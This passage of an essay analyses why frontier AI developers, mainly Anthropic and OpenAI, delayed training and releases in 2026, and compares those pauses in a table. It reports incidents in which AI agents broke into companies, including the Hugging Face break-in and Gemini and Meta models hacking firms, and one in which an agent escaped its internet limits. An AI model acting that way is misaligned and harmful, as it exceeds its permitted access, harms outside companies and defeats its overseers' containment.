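- It moved the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It plans to use the time to protect the models against theft and improve their alignment, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. This pause has no fixed length, and some launches have already slipped.
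- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at improving later ones.

The 14-day wait is an experiment, and Amodei said that the period might grow longer. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during the 14 days, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If that model would make them 20% faster, for example, the wait would cost a little under three days of research:

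14 days × 20% = 2.8 days

The delay to pretraining sets Anthropic back much more. Constantin reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI that helps improve itself for a leap in Gemini's performance.

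Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. That added about $90 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion, far more than the $1.55 billion in revenue deferred in the earlier example of a six-week delay. But Anthropic's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to $1.3 trillion in less than two weeks, so a 7% change could easily have had another cause. Rumours had spread over the same weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

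Anthropic also says that outside evaluators from organisations including METR and SecureBio now have "employee-like" access to its models. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that developers are withholding some of the promised access to protect trade secrets. If he is right, competition can weaken a safety measure even after a company has publicly committed to it.

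Anthropic also hoped to influence its competitors. Johnson interprets the pause as an attempt to get other frontier developers to call for a larger halt. Within hours, Altman and Brockman published their own essay in favour of limits on AI development, citing OpenAI's September pause as proof of the company's commitment. Some of the racing models predict that one developer's delay leads another to slow down, but the essay does not show this, because OpenAI's pause had begun before Anthropic's announcement.

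### The decisions compared

A dash means that no clear information is available.

| Date and developer | Competitive situation | Trigger | What changed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Google | Several close rivals | – | Safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the model | Outsiders could not check the tests in the meantime |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Several close rivals | Reported pressure to release quickly | Some safety tests took days instead of months | Less time to find dangers |
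| December 2025, OpenAI | Gemini 3 ahead on many benchmarks | Google's release of Gemini 3 | Staff concentrated on ChatGPT | Delays to advertising and other products |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Competition with OpenAI for businesses | Skill of Mythos at cyberattacks | Only selected customers could use Mythos | Sales to everyone else, amount unknown |
| July and August 2026, OpenAI | Anthropic ahead among US businesses | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible skill at cyberattacks | Two-week pause in some training, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | – |
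| September 2026, OpenAI | Heavy demand for the newly released Astra | An agent's escape from internet limits | Pause in training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | "Real competitive cost", amount unknown |
| 28 September 2026, OpenAI | Astra already on sale | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Sales of the new model, amount unknown |
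| 30 September 2026, Google | New models from OpenAI and Anthropic | – | Restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon | – |
| 30 November 2026, Anthropic | Google reporting rapid progress | No specific incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks, some releases paused, 14-day wait before research use | Six weeks or more of progress, revenue unknown |

Developers hurried in 2025 and held back in 2026, although competition was intense throughout the period. Something besides competition must have made caution more attractive or haste more dangerous.

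### Why the pauses came in 2026

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company restricted its training soon after discovering its agents' role in the July break-in, and announced the second pause within days of the September escape. Both times, it changed the systems that had failed.

Google and Meta also had incidents, but neither is known to have paused its training. According to KTVU, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, and Meta disclosed that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a test. Their incidents may have been less serious than OpenAI's, but managers clearly had some choice about how to respond.

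Amodei said that no particular incident had caused Anthropic's November delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But Prothom Alo reported that in September he had given the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing ability to improve itself as his main reasons for wanting a slower pace. The break-in, a competitor's accident, may therefore have made Anthropic more careful.

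KTVU reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. If so, this was the most direct effect of staff pressure. Altman discussed a possible joint pause at a company meeting in early September, after several resignations and public warnings. He later said the pace of AI development had been a major topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

Anthropic is also vulnerable to pressure from researchers, because many choose the company for its reputation. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

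Anthropic's reputation was under attack by November. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. Coxon spoke at the protest. Anthropic would find it harder to recruit researchers if they stopped seeing it as unusually careful, so a costly delay could help it compete for staff.

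Still, staff had complained publicly since at least 2024, and the pauses came only after the incidents of 2026. The incidents probably gave worried employees a stronger case, because they could point to a break-in at a real company, while Leike had to argue mainly about future systems.

Political pressure was also growing. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump. Anthropic announced its delay less than a month after a midterm election marked by a backlash against AI, and six days after Axios published its report on unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, that report led Democratic politicians, including Representative Greg Casar, to call for more oversight of the developers.

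Amodei asked for compulsory tests and legal limits on AI that improves itself. He also opposed any weakening of liability, and thezvi quotes him as writing, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Developers may hope that voluntary restraint will win them milder rules, but that would not explain these proposals well. Strict rules could still suit Anthropic if they prevented less careful rivals from overtaking it.

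Fear of lawsuits is also a plausible motive for a pause, because a hacked company can identify its loss and often the developer responsible, which makes a claim easier than for most harms from AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly given liability as its reason for a pause, but companies rarely admit to such a motive.

The prospect of selling shares could have given a developer reason either to pursue new capabilities or to be more cautious. Prothom Alo noted in September that every new capability could help justify a share sale or another funding round. But a serious accident just before the sale could have driven buyers away.

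Anthropic raised about $80 billion on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later. This timing is more consistent with the company finding it easier to announce a costly delay once it had the money than with it delaying mainly to reassure buyers, since an announcement before the sale would have reassured them more. But Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so managers may have decided on the delay before the listing. OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, so its pauses were not preparation for an imminent one, though it still had private investors to satisfy.

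These influences overlapped so much that the public record does not show how much each one mattered. In September alone, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace, an OpenAI agent escaped its limits, and company leaders signed the White House accord. Internal records of when managers first proposed each pause would help, as would evidence of which delays they rejected.

Customers' influence is the hardest to find. No customer appears to have publicly asked OpenAI or Anthropic for any of the pauses, although one could have done so privately. Amodei attributes the spread of responsible practices between companies mostly to recruitment, adding only that there is "sometimes" a similar effect among customers.

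Business customers had some reason to welcome the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since they did not want agents that exceeded their instructions. They gain much less when Anthropic better protects its models from theft, because a thief would mainly threaten Anthropic and the public. For most customers, the delay means a longer wait for a more capable model.
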